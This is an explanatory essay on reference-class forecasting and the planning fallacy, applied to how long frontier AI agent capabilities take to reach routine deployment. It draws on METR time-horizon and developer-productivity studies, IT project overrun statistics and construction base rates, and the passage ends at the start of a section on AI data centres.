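# Reference-class forecasting of how fast frontier AI capabilities reach real deployment

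## What is being forecast, and what the outside view is

Reference-class forecasting predicts how a plan will turn out from how similar plans turned out, instead of from the plan's own details. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the idea in the 1970s, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later made it a working procedure for large transport projects. It can also be used to forecast when an AI capability shown in a laboratory will be in routine use. People ask this above all about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision. One can answer by studying what the agents can do, how fast they improve and what still goes wrong, or by looking up how long comparable cases took.

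*Beware the ‘inside view’* describes a team that Kahneman gathered in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. The team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, a dean of education and an expert on curricula. After about a year they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half. Next he asked Fox how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox estimated that about 40 percent had never finished. Of the rest, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but by then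 the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the textbook.

The team's own estimate was an inside view, a forecast built from the details of the particular plan. Fox's answer about the other teams was an outside view, a forecast built from the outcomes of similar past cases, which form the reference class. The members based their estimate on evidence, extrapolating from the number of chapters they had planned and the time the first two had taken. But the first chapters were easier than the rest, and nobody could have predicted the specific divorces, illnesses and quarrels with the bureaucracy that followed. Fox knew the record of the other teams but still wrote down an estimate within the group's range, and he did not connect the two until Kahneman asked.

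One man's recollection of one committee is weak evidence, and Kahneman calls the closeness of the outside forecast a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the inside view is far off.

Probability gives another reason to expect inside views to underestimate how long a project will take. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published as a paper in 1979), Kahneman and Tversky point out that a building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, bad weather or other mishaps. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be large. With ten independent mishaps at 5 percent each, it is about 40 percent. People who add time to allow for this usually add too little, because they anchor on their original estimate. Kahneman and Tversky called the result the planning fallacy, the tendency to predict that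 one's own task will finish sooner than similar tasks have, and psychologists later tested it in experiments.

### From past cases to a number

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reduces the method to three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, meaning the average and also the spread.
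3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The choice of class causes most of the disputes. Placing the new case takes some care too, since a forecaster usually does know something particular about it and ought not to throw that away. Kahneman and Tversky give a rule for how much of it to keep:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates of this kind and the outcomes that followed. Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, in a category where the average is 4,000. The publisher can compute r from good records of past predictions or, without them, ask how often he would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If he says 80 percent of the time, doubling that share and subtracting one gives 0.6, a rough estimate of r. The corrected estimate is then 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000,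 or 8,800 copies. The forecast ranges from the class average, when r is zero and the publisher's impression has no predictive value, to his original 12,000, when r is one.

A similar rule covers the range around the estimate. Under standard assumptions, the width of the range for one case is the width for the class multiplied by √(1 − r²), so an r of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8 percent. A forecaster with modest skill should therefore be almost as unsure about one case as about the whole class. Without this correction, people tend to set ranges that are too narrow. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky review, people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98 percent of the time, but the true value fell outside them in more than a quarter of cases.

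They acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically, and that some questions seem to have no reference class, such as when leukemia will be cured. Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, acknowledges that precedents are also hard to find for unfamiliar technologies, and adds that a method based on precedent may miss outcomes that have none. Both problems apply to forecasts about AI agents.

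### Five dates for one system

Unlike the committee's question, which had one clear end point (a finished draft), "When will AI agents arrive?" has several possible end points. A deployment lag is the time from the first laboratory demonstration of an ability to its routine use at a stated scale, and at least three other dates fall in between. The table uses an invented agent that reconciles company accounts as an example.

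| Stage | What marks it in this example | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Ability shown in the lab | The agent passes a test on sample accounts | 0 |
| Internal use | The lab runs it on its own books | 3 |
| Public release | Any firm can buy it | 12 |
| First adopters | A few firms trust it with live accounts | 18 |
| Routine use at a stated scale | Half of large firms use it every month | 72 |

Four different lags can be correct for the same product, depending on which stages are compared. The lag is three months from the lab test to internal use, a year from the test to release, five years from release to routine use, and six years from the test to routine use. The stated scale matters as much as the stage. If "routine" meant use by a tenth of large firms instead of half, the date of routine use might fall years earlier.

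In older industries, facilities can start operating well before they are in full use. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a RAND Corporation study of 44 chemical plants built by firms such as 3M and du Pont. A year after start-up, about half of the plants were producing at less than 75 percent of their planned capacity, and a quarter at less than 50 percent, although a record of opening dates alone would have counted them all as deployed.

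For AI, internal use is the hardest stage to put a date on, because the labs control the evidence. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI speeds up research at the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still share its broadest conclusions. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's work on AI research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. A lab can evidently benefit a great deal from using its models internally, and public adoption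 figures don't record that use.

### Measuring ability in the lab

The starting date also needs a definition. Labs mostly show an ability on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores on different benchmarks do not share a unit, so METR proposed a common one, the time horizon, in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes successfully 50% of the time.

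METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter.

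A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. The human times are for a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than a colleague who knows the code. The tasks are also well defined, with success criteria that a program can check, and METR found that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole.

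*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports METR's latest measurements, which use longer and more open-ended tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold a year, compared with somewhat under fourfold a year from 2019 through 2025, when it doubled a little less than twice a year.

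The doubling time is more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error, but at the current pace that is only a little over four months of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal amounts of progress. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

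The bigger doubt for deployment is whether performance on tidy tasks predicts performance on real ones. METR's update included work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on AI in their own daily work. At 80 percent success, the horizon inferred from the models' general benchmark scores is 33 times the one OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times Google's. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam converted the benchmark figures from a broader index of ability instead of using METR's direct measurements. A factor of 33 is about five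 doublings, so if horizons on real work grew as fast as those on benchmarks, real work would trail by a year and a half even inside the labs, before any delay in customer adoption. Naam finds that the gap is widening.

### One late product or a habit of lateness

Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula tempers extreme estimates but doesn't correct a constant bias, which matters when forecasting dates. If a forecaster always predicts exactly half the true time, the forecasts correlate perfectly with the outcomes, so r is one and the formula leaves them unchanged. The simplest measure of a constant bias is the overrun ratio, which is actual time or cost divided by forecast time or cost. A ratio of 1.0 means the project went to plan, and 2.0 means it took double the forecast. Kahneman's committee expected to take two years and took eight, a ratio of 4.0. Builders began the Sydney Opera House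 in 1959 and it opened in 1973, ten years late according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues. It took fourteen years instead of the planned four, a ratio of 3.5.

Ratios also ease the shortage of precedents by making different kinds of projects comparable. A bridge and a piece of software differ greatly in duration and cost, but Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing projects by percentage overrun, because that depends on how realistic planners are, and planners in different fields are similar.

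However, the ratio is only as reliable as the dates used to calculate it. Suppose someone had forecast that the invented accounting agent would arrive "within two years" of the lab test. The forecast was too cautious if it is scored against public release at month 12, which gives a ratio of 0.5, but the ratio is 3.0 if it is scored against routine use at month 72.

A single ratio of 3.0 shows only that one forecast was wrong. Evidence of systematic optimism requires errors in the same direction across many forecasts. Flyvbjerg argues that if poor data and crude models were to blame, errors would scatter around an average near zero and shrink as methods improved. In transport projects he found averages clearly different from zero and no improvement over decades. The British Treasury similarly described a "demonstrated, systematic, tendency" to be overly optimistic in public procurement in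 2003. This bias can be an honest mistake, or it can come from strategic misrepresentation, in which people deliberately make an overly favourable forecast to win approval, money or attention. For example, politicians published a low first budget for the Opera House to get the project approved before an election.

A plain average of the ratios of actual to forecast time would exaggerate how late AI forecasts run. If one project takes twice its forecast time and another takes half, the ratios average 1.25 even though the two errors cancel. The median, or an average of logarithms, avoids this. Forecasts whose event hasn't happened yet have no final ratio, but leaving them out makes the record look better than it is. Fox's range of seven to ten years had a similar flaw, because it left out the teams that gave up. Forecasts about the same product in the same year also aren't independent, so ten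 of them are closer to one observation than to ten.

Forecasts of lab ability and forecasts of deployment should be scored separately, because their errors can run in opposite directions. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. By early March a new Claude model had a time horizon of roughly 12 hours, up from 5, with a wide margin of error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. By November METR's estimate was about a working week, measured on a revised set of tasks.

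## Experiments on predicting how long work takes

Bad luck could explain why one committee took eight years instead of two, so psychologists looked for the planning fallacy in larger samples. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished had expected to take 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. The other four had not finished two semesters later, when the researchers stopped keeping records. The students also gave a worst-case date, and fewer than half of them met even that.

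Smaller jobs, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, took about 1.8 times as long as students predicted. On average the students felt at least 70 percent sure of finishing on time, but they did so only about 40 percent of the time. Students who knew in advance that the researchers would check their predictions against the results were just as optimistic as the rest, so the optimism was probably sincere.

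Another group thought aloud while predicting how long their work would take. About 71 percent of their remarks concerned plans for the work, 7 percent past experience and 3 percent possible problems. Most could remember being late before, but they attributed their own delays to temporary, one-off causes more than they did a friend's delays.

Buehler and colleagues then tried to correct the optimism. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Some students only predicted when they would finish. Others first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group also worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. In a separate experiment, observers read about the students who had received no prompt, saw their predictions, and predicted when those students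 would finish.

| Who predicted | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Students who connected the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

Recalling the past made no significant difference by itself. Connecting it to the task removed the bias, and 60 percent of the students who did so finished by their predicted date, compared with 29 percent of students given no prompt. But the average error hardly changed, because some students now predicted a date that was too late while others still predicted one that was too early. Writing out a slower scenario may have helped as much as thinking about the past. Students would have been too pessimistic if they had based their predictions only on their own history. They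 remembered finishing about a day before most deadlines, but they finished the tutorial about three days before the one-week deadline and five days before the two-week one.

Of the observers, 48 percent mentioned a student's past record, compared with 2 percent of the students themselves. The observers' predictions were 1.7 days too late on average. An outside view can evidently correct the average of many forecasts without making any single predicted date more reliable.

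### Misremembered durations

Buehler and colleagues' explanation is that people know roughly how long things take but don't use that knowledge. The main rival explanation is that the knowledge is wrong. Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, found that people underestimate past durations much as they do future ones. Experience with a task and the delay before estimating affected both kinds of estimate in the same way, and people did not tend to underestimate when the task was new to them.

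The bias also depends on how long the task is. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (2008), Roy and Christenfeld used tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks shorter than two minutes and underestimate the duration of longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting.

If people mispredict how long a task will take because they misremember how long past tasks took, accurate records should help. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, gave people measured durations before they predicted, and accuracy improved in all three experiments. In one, the researchers approached people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades and told them how long the task had taken others on average. Buehler's students had only their own recollections, which may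 be why their predictions became less biased but no more accurate.

Forecasts of a new technology, or of anything nobody has done before, should not run early if people underestimate only because they misremember how long past tasks took. They could still run early if people underestimate because they imagine the plan going smoothly. The memory experiments, however, measured minutes of continuous work. Buehler's tutorial took about an hour, but students finished it about a week after receiving it, so a student who remembered the hour perfectly could still have finished later than predicted. A deployment lag is also elapsed time, and much of it is spent on things other than the work itself.

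### Developers with and without AI

The best-known experiment on AI and working time is now dated, because it tested tools from the first half of 2025. METR ran it with 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

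The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). After the trial, and despite months of using AI, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. They were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged how AI would affect their speed.

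Outside experts did worse. Becker and colleagues described the design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted a time saving of 39 percent and the specialists 38 percent. Buehler's observers had been more cautious than the people doing the work, but they were judging students, who are well known for finishing late. The experts had little comparable experience to draw on, and the evidence available was misleading. Earlier experiments had found speed-ups of 21 and 56 percent on coding tasks that the researchers had set, so a forecaster who used them as the reference class would also have predicted a saving.

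The slowdown probably happened partly because the developers already knew their code very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines, and the developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising the result to smaller or unfamiliar projects, or to later models.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut working time by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, since the intervals run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for new ones.

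METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR therefore thinks the true time saving is probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the data and finds an overall speed-up of 6 percent, rising to about 20 percent under assumptions deliberately chosen to give a high estimate.

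The first trial had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant recalled not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

If the 18 percent figure is roughly right, the developers' forecast of a 24 percent saving was wrong mainly about timing, since something close to it came true within about a year. The trials also show that such forecasts are hard to score, because few people will give up a routine tool for an experiment, and those who depend on it most are the least likely to take part.

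### Correcting the forecasts of real projects

Governments have applied the outside view to budgets for two decades. In 2002 a study for the British Treasury found that 50 large public projects had cost an average of 38 percent more than estimated. The next year the Treasury made reference-class forecasting compulsory for large projects. Planners now add a percentage, called an uplift, to their estimates, based on the record of similar projects. The less risk they accept, the larger the uplift. A P50 uplift leaves a 50 percent chance of an overrun, and a P80 uplift leaves a 20 percent chance.

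*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 British transport projects that were approved after the change and finished before 2019. Their average cost overrun was 5 percent, and 62 percent stayed within budget, compared with the planners' target of 50 percent. The paper also examined 68 American projects whose planners had not used the method. Those planners aimed for 70 percent to stay within budget, but only 53 percent did.

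The fall from 38 to 5 percent probably overstates what the method achieved. The earlier figure comes from a different sample, because Britain had not kept the older records. Park could include only completed projects, and counted only cost increases after construction approval, although much of the increase usually comes before it. The American projects ran over by just 8 percent on average without the method. A larger budget is also harder to exceed, even if forecasts have not improved. The correction moved the average but, as with Buehler's students, left a wide spread, with individual British projects ranging from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over.

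Most of this evidence concerns money rather than dates. Park notes that Britain's Department for Transport applied the method only to costs, though the department's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* covers later research that also looked at delays and benefits that fell short.

In *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) studied 25 road projects and found that a schedule set at the earliest planning stage needed 26 percent more time for an even chance of being met, and 75 percent more for an 80 percent chance. A four-year plan would become about five years for an even chance and seven for an 80 percent chance. By the time construction was ready to begin, these uplifts had fallen to 8 and 26 percent.

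The researchers tested the cost uplifts by leaving out one project at a time and calculating the uplift from the others. Across 18 projects, the P50 uplift would have covered the cost in 9 cases and the P80 uplift in 14. A left-out project falls below the median of the other 17 if its overrun is in the lower half of the 18, and above it otherwise, so the P50 uplift was certain to cover 9. The P80 result is a little more informative, but it too tests the method only on projects from the same collection, so it doesn't show whether the next project will resemble them. The researchers themselves had dropped projects from before 1993 because the government's estimating methods had changed.

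Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found generally favourable results, with important exceptions. In Iceland, road forecasts were already good enough that the method added little. Using it on 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones. The review also describes ways to defeat the correction. For example, sponsors who know an uplift will be added can submit a lower estimate to begin with.

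Denmark used reference-class forecasting to budget a 23.6-billion-kroner replacement of its railway signals, which parliament approved in 2009. In *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, Themsen (2019) reports that the managers later announced they would spend the whole 4.3-billion-kroner reserve, finish at least nine years late and scale back the project's ambitions. One failure cannot refute the method, because its forecasts allow for some overruns. But Themsen objects more broadly that the people who prepare an estimate have their own interests, and that adding a statistical step does not remove those interests.

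### Honest error and strategic misrepresentation

Honest error and strategic misrepresentation differ in what the forecaster privately believes. Buehler's students believed their wrong predictions, and the experts METR paid for accuracy most likely did too. A sponsor who expects a railway to cost two billion but writes down one billion is deliberately misrepresenting the cost. Better information can help correct an honest error, but it won't change the sponsor's forecast, because the sponsor already has it.

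Park reports that Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagree about whether reference-class forecasting can help when politics is the main cause of bad forecasts. Flyvbjerg sees little potential for it in those cases. Kahneman thinks it can work if an independent body does the checking, because the figures then come from past results and not from the sponsor's estimate. The British record fits Kahneman's view, since public projects improved even though their sponsors had reasons to understate costs.

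Some evidence also bears on how much the motive matters. Before the reform, British projects with conventional public funding ran 47 percent over their estimates, while those with private finance ran over by 1 percent. Park attributes the difference to private investors having little reason to exaggerate the merits of a project they would have to pay for. The Treasury's consultants instead credited more careful preparation and the transfer of risk to private firms. The sample included only 11 privately financed projects, too few to show which explanation is right.

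An AI lab's public forecast can contain both misrepresentation and honest error. Suppose a lab announces that its agents will handle most customer service within two years, its engineers privately expect three, and it actually takes six. Of the four-year gap between forecast and result, one year is misrepresentation and three are honest error. Outsiders see only the two-year forecast and the six-year result, an overrun ratio of 3.0. Showing the engineers how long earlier products took might correct the honest error, but the misrepresentation would remain as long as an early date helped the lab attract investors, customers or staff.

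Public dates can also be too early without anyone lying, if a company's most hopeful people are the ones who speak for it. Incentives sometimes make the dates later instead, because a lab that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to make its technology sound distant. A forecaster can sometimes tell whether a public statement reflects sincere belief or incentives by comparing it with internal plans, or with what the same people predict when they are paid only for being right.

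### From single tasks to a whole industry

Buehler's students were predicting how long their own work would take, over days or weeks, on tasks they largely controlled. How fast an industry adopts AI agents depends on customers, regulators and many competing firms, none of which a forecaster controls. The students' overrun ratios of 1.6 and 1.8 therefore can't be used to estimate how much later than forecast AI adoption will happen.

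It is also unclear whether a company's forecast shares the biases of an individual's. Critics cited by Cantarelli and colleagues argue that teams of estimators may cancel out one another's optimism. But Buehler and colleagues cite research in which groups made more extreme judgments than individuals, and a study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long power-station overhauls would take. Another difference is that the spread of a technology usually has no deadline to keep it on schedule. Four-fifths of the students with an outside deadline for an academic project met it, even though most missed their own predictions.

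METR's trials measured working time on single tasks, not adoption. Many developers in the first trial kept using Cursor although it had slowed them down, and some found that working with AI took less effort. People can adopt a tool before it saves them any time, so a forecast that assumes adoption will follow measured productivity gains could predict adoption too late.

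## Records of finished IT projects and large construction projects

Deploying AI agents in a large organisation is partly an IT project, because somebody has to connect them to existing systems, decide what they may access and test the result. It is debatable whether IT projects are the right reference class, but their records are far larger than any experiment on students and cover whole organisations.

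### What IT projects cost

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that firms and US government agencies finished between 2002 and 2014. The researchers could calculate the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 of them. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project cost about what its planners had estimated, but a few very large overruns raised the mean to 1.8. The largest was on a small workflow customisation, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much.

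The researchers describe overruns and underruns as about equally common. Forty percent of the projects cost more than estimated, and the other 60 percent cost the estimated amount or less.

The large overruns form a fat tail, which means that extreme outcomes are far more common than a bell curve allows. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted them with a power law, a curve on which the share of projects beyond a threshold falls by the same factor each time the threshold doubles:

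share of tail projects with a ratio above x = (x / x₀)^−(α − 1)

Here x₀ is the ratio at which the tail begins, and a lower exponent α means a fatter tail. For cost, the best fit had x₀ = 2.0 and α = 2.3. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, this curve implies that 41 percent cost more than four times the estimate and 12 percent cost more than ten times.

About one IT project in ten at least doubled in cost (495 of 4,677, or 10.6 percent). The paper originally put 26.5 percent of the observations in this tail, which looks like a share of all projects. A one-page *Author's clarification* (2023) explains that the percentage refers only to the 1,870 projects that overran.

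On the fitted curve, the tenth of projects in the tail cost 8.7 times their estimates on average and account for about half of the overall mean of 1.8. Adding 80 percent to every budget would therefore be too much for most projects and far too little for the few with very large overruns.

Predictions about rarer cases depend on the fitted curve, although the count of 495 does not. When the researchers refitted the curve to random resamples of their data, the ratio at which the tail began varied a good deal (mean 2.05, standard deviation 1.22). However, a power law fit better than the main alternative, a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail. Ratios above ten were even more common than the power law predicts.

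In part of that extreme range the exponent falls below 2, and a power law with such an exponent has no finite mean. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that IT projects have no average cost overrun. Real projects do have a finite average, though, because somebody eventually stops paying. Even so, a small sample will probably miss the largest overruns, so its average will probably be too low.

The fat tail appeared in small and large projects and in several kinds of business software. Overruns did not shrink significantly over the 13 years of data.

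### How one fault can multiply

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from links between the parts of a system. A fault in a part that many others depend on can force changes in all of them.

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) describes a project at the clothing company Levi Strauss, which set out to replace its mix of national computer systems on a budget of less than $5 million. Walmart, a major customer, required the new system to work with its own supply-chain software. Weak financial controls then nearly forced Levi Strauss to restate its accounts. During the switchover it could not fill orders, and it closed its three US distribution centres for a week. In the second quarter of 2008 the company took a charge of $192.5 million for the botched project.

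To explore the idea, Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated 5,000 projects, each with 300 components that were supposed to cost one unit apiece. About half had no other components depending on them, 150 had one to five, one had 25 and one had 75. In each run, one random component overran and cost up to 280 units. The overrun then spread in full to every component that depended on it, and on to their dependents.

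If the largest overrun occurs in an isolated component, the project costs 579 units instead of 300, a ratio of 1.9. If it occurs in the component with 75 dependents, the ratio is about 72, not counting any further spread of the fault.

The simulated overruns followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data. But the simulated tail began at a ratio of about 29 instead of 2, so the model produced far more disasters than real projects do. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also chose the pattern of links themselves and took the 280-unit maximum from the worst real project. The simulation shows that linked components can produce a fat tail, but not that they caused the one in the real data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on real projects.

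The simulation also covers only cost, and delays combine differently from cost overruns. If two teams work in parallel and each finishes a month late, the company pays for both extra months, but the project is only one month late.

### How late IT projects finish

Deployment forecasts are about dates, so the more relevant figures are the planned and actual durations that Flyvbjerg and colleagues had for 962 projects. The ratio of actual to planned duration also has a power-law tail, with an exponent of 3.3. The tail starts at a ratio of 1.08, meaning projects that took 8 percent longer than planned. The share of projects in the tail that took more than twice as long as planned is (2 / 1.08)^−2.3, or 24 percent. The same formula gives the other rows of the table.

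| Actual time compared with plan | Share of projects more than 8% late | A 12-month plan takes more than |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1.5 times | 47% | 18 months |
| Over 2 times | 24% | 24 months |
| Over 3 times | 10% | 36 months |
| Over 5 times | 3% | 60 months |

These are shares of late projects only. For example, if half of all projects ran more than 8 percent late, about 12 percent of all projects would take more than twice as long as planned.

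The tail for time is thinner than the tail for cost. Of the projects that exceed the time threshold, 20 percent also exceed twice that threshold, compared with 41 percent for cost. One possible reason is that managers can often meet a deadline by spending more money or dropping features.

Under a power law, the longer a very late project has already run, the longer its expected remaining time. Suppose a project planned for 12 months is unfinished after 24. The curve implies an even chance that it will run past month 32, another eight months. If it is still unfinished after 36 months, it has an even chance of running past month 49, another thirteen.

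The curve describes only the late projects, so the typical delay has to come from another source. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average budget of $130 million. The typical project had no cost overrun but took 24 percent longer than planned, which adds almost nine months to a three-year plan. However, 18 percent of projects ran more than 25 percent over budget, and these typically cost 130 percent more than planned but took only 41 percent longer. Projects that the people involved described as unique were three times as likely to end up in this group, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a new AI system as too unusual to compare with anything.

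One in six of the 1,471 projects in the 2011 study had large overruns, averaging 200 percent on cost and almost 70 percent on schedule. The three studies come from the same research group and draw partly on US government records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies.

*Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) reports much longer delays in 106 projects at Landmark Graphics, a Houston software company. On average, the projects took twice as long as estimated, and the worst ran almost 700 percent over. Little concluded that the ratios of actual to estimated duration followed a lognormal distribution rather than a bell curve.

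Landmark's record looks unusual beside the older studies that Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) review in *Double Whammy*. An analysis of ten surveys from 1984 to 2002 found an average schedule overrun of 22 percent. In a survey of auditors, 30 to 40 percent of projects had got out of control and finished 133 percent behind schedule, while the rest finished 22 percent behind. A comparison of five organisations found that each had its own pattern of bias, so a company's own record, if it has kept one, may be a better guide than an industry average.

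### Base rates for large construction projects

Construction has longer records than IT. The best-known collection is in Flyvbjerg's book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which covers projects from Olympic Games to power stations. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 91.5 percent of these projects went over budget, over schedule or both, and the mean cost overrun was 62 percent. The 91.5 percent includes projects that finished on time but over budget, so it does not show how often projects are late.

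Overruns vary widely by type of project. Nuclear power plants cost 120 percent more than planned on average and took 65 percent longer, according to the passage quoted in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Lin's *The sobering reality of project cost overruns* gives the book's average cost overrun for nuclear waste storage as 238 percent, the highest of any type. Percival's *When IT projects go wild* uses the same data to compare IT with other types of project. Every Olympic Games went over budget, as did 97 percent of nuclear power projects. Only 18 percent of IT projects went more than 50 percent over budget, a share near the middle of the range across project types, but the average overrun among those projects was 453 percent.

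Rail projects have a milder record. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, compared Edinburgh's tram line with 63 earlier light-rail projects, of which 6 percent had cost overruns of at least 143 percent. At an early stage, the tram's planners were more than 95 percent certain of staying within the available funding, although their data suggested a 20 percent risk of exceeding it. The line cost 52 percent more than planned, after adjusting for inflation.

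| Type of project | Extra cost | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants, average | 120% | 65% |
| Unusual civil engineering, upper allowance in British guidance | 66% | 25% |
| Public-sector IT with large cost overruns, median | 130% | 41% |
| Public-sector IT, typical project | 0% | 24% |

In the first three rows, the percentage cost overrun is roughly two to three times the percentage time overrun. The best-known overrun figures measure cost, so anyone who applies them to dates will forecast too much delay. In the last row, the risk is forecasting too little delay, because a forecaster who sees that most IT projects meet their budgets might assume that they also finish on time.

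### AI data centres

AI data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run their models, are both construction projects and IT projects. They also directly affect the deployment of agents, because a shortage of chips limits how many agents can run and raises the price of using them.

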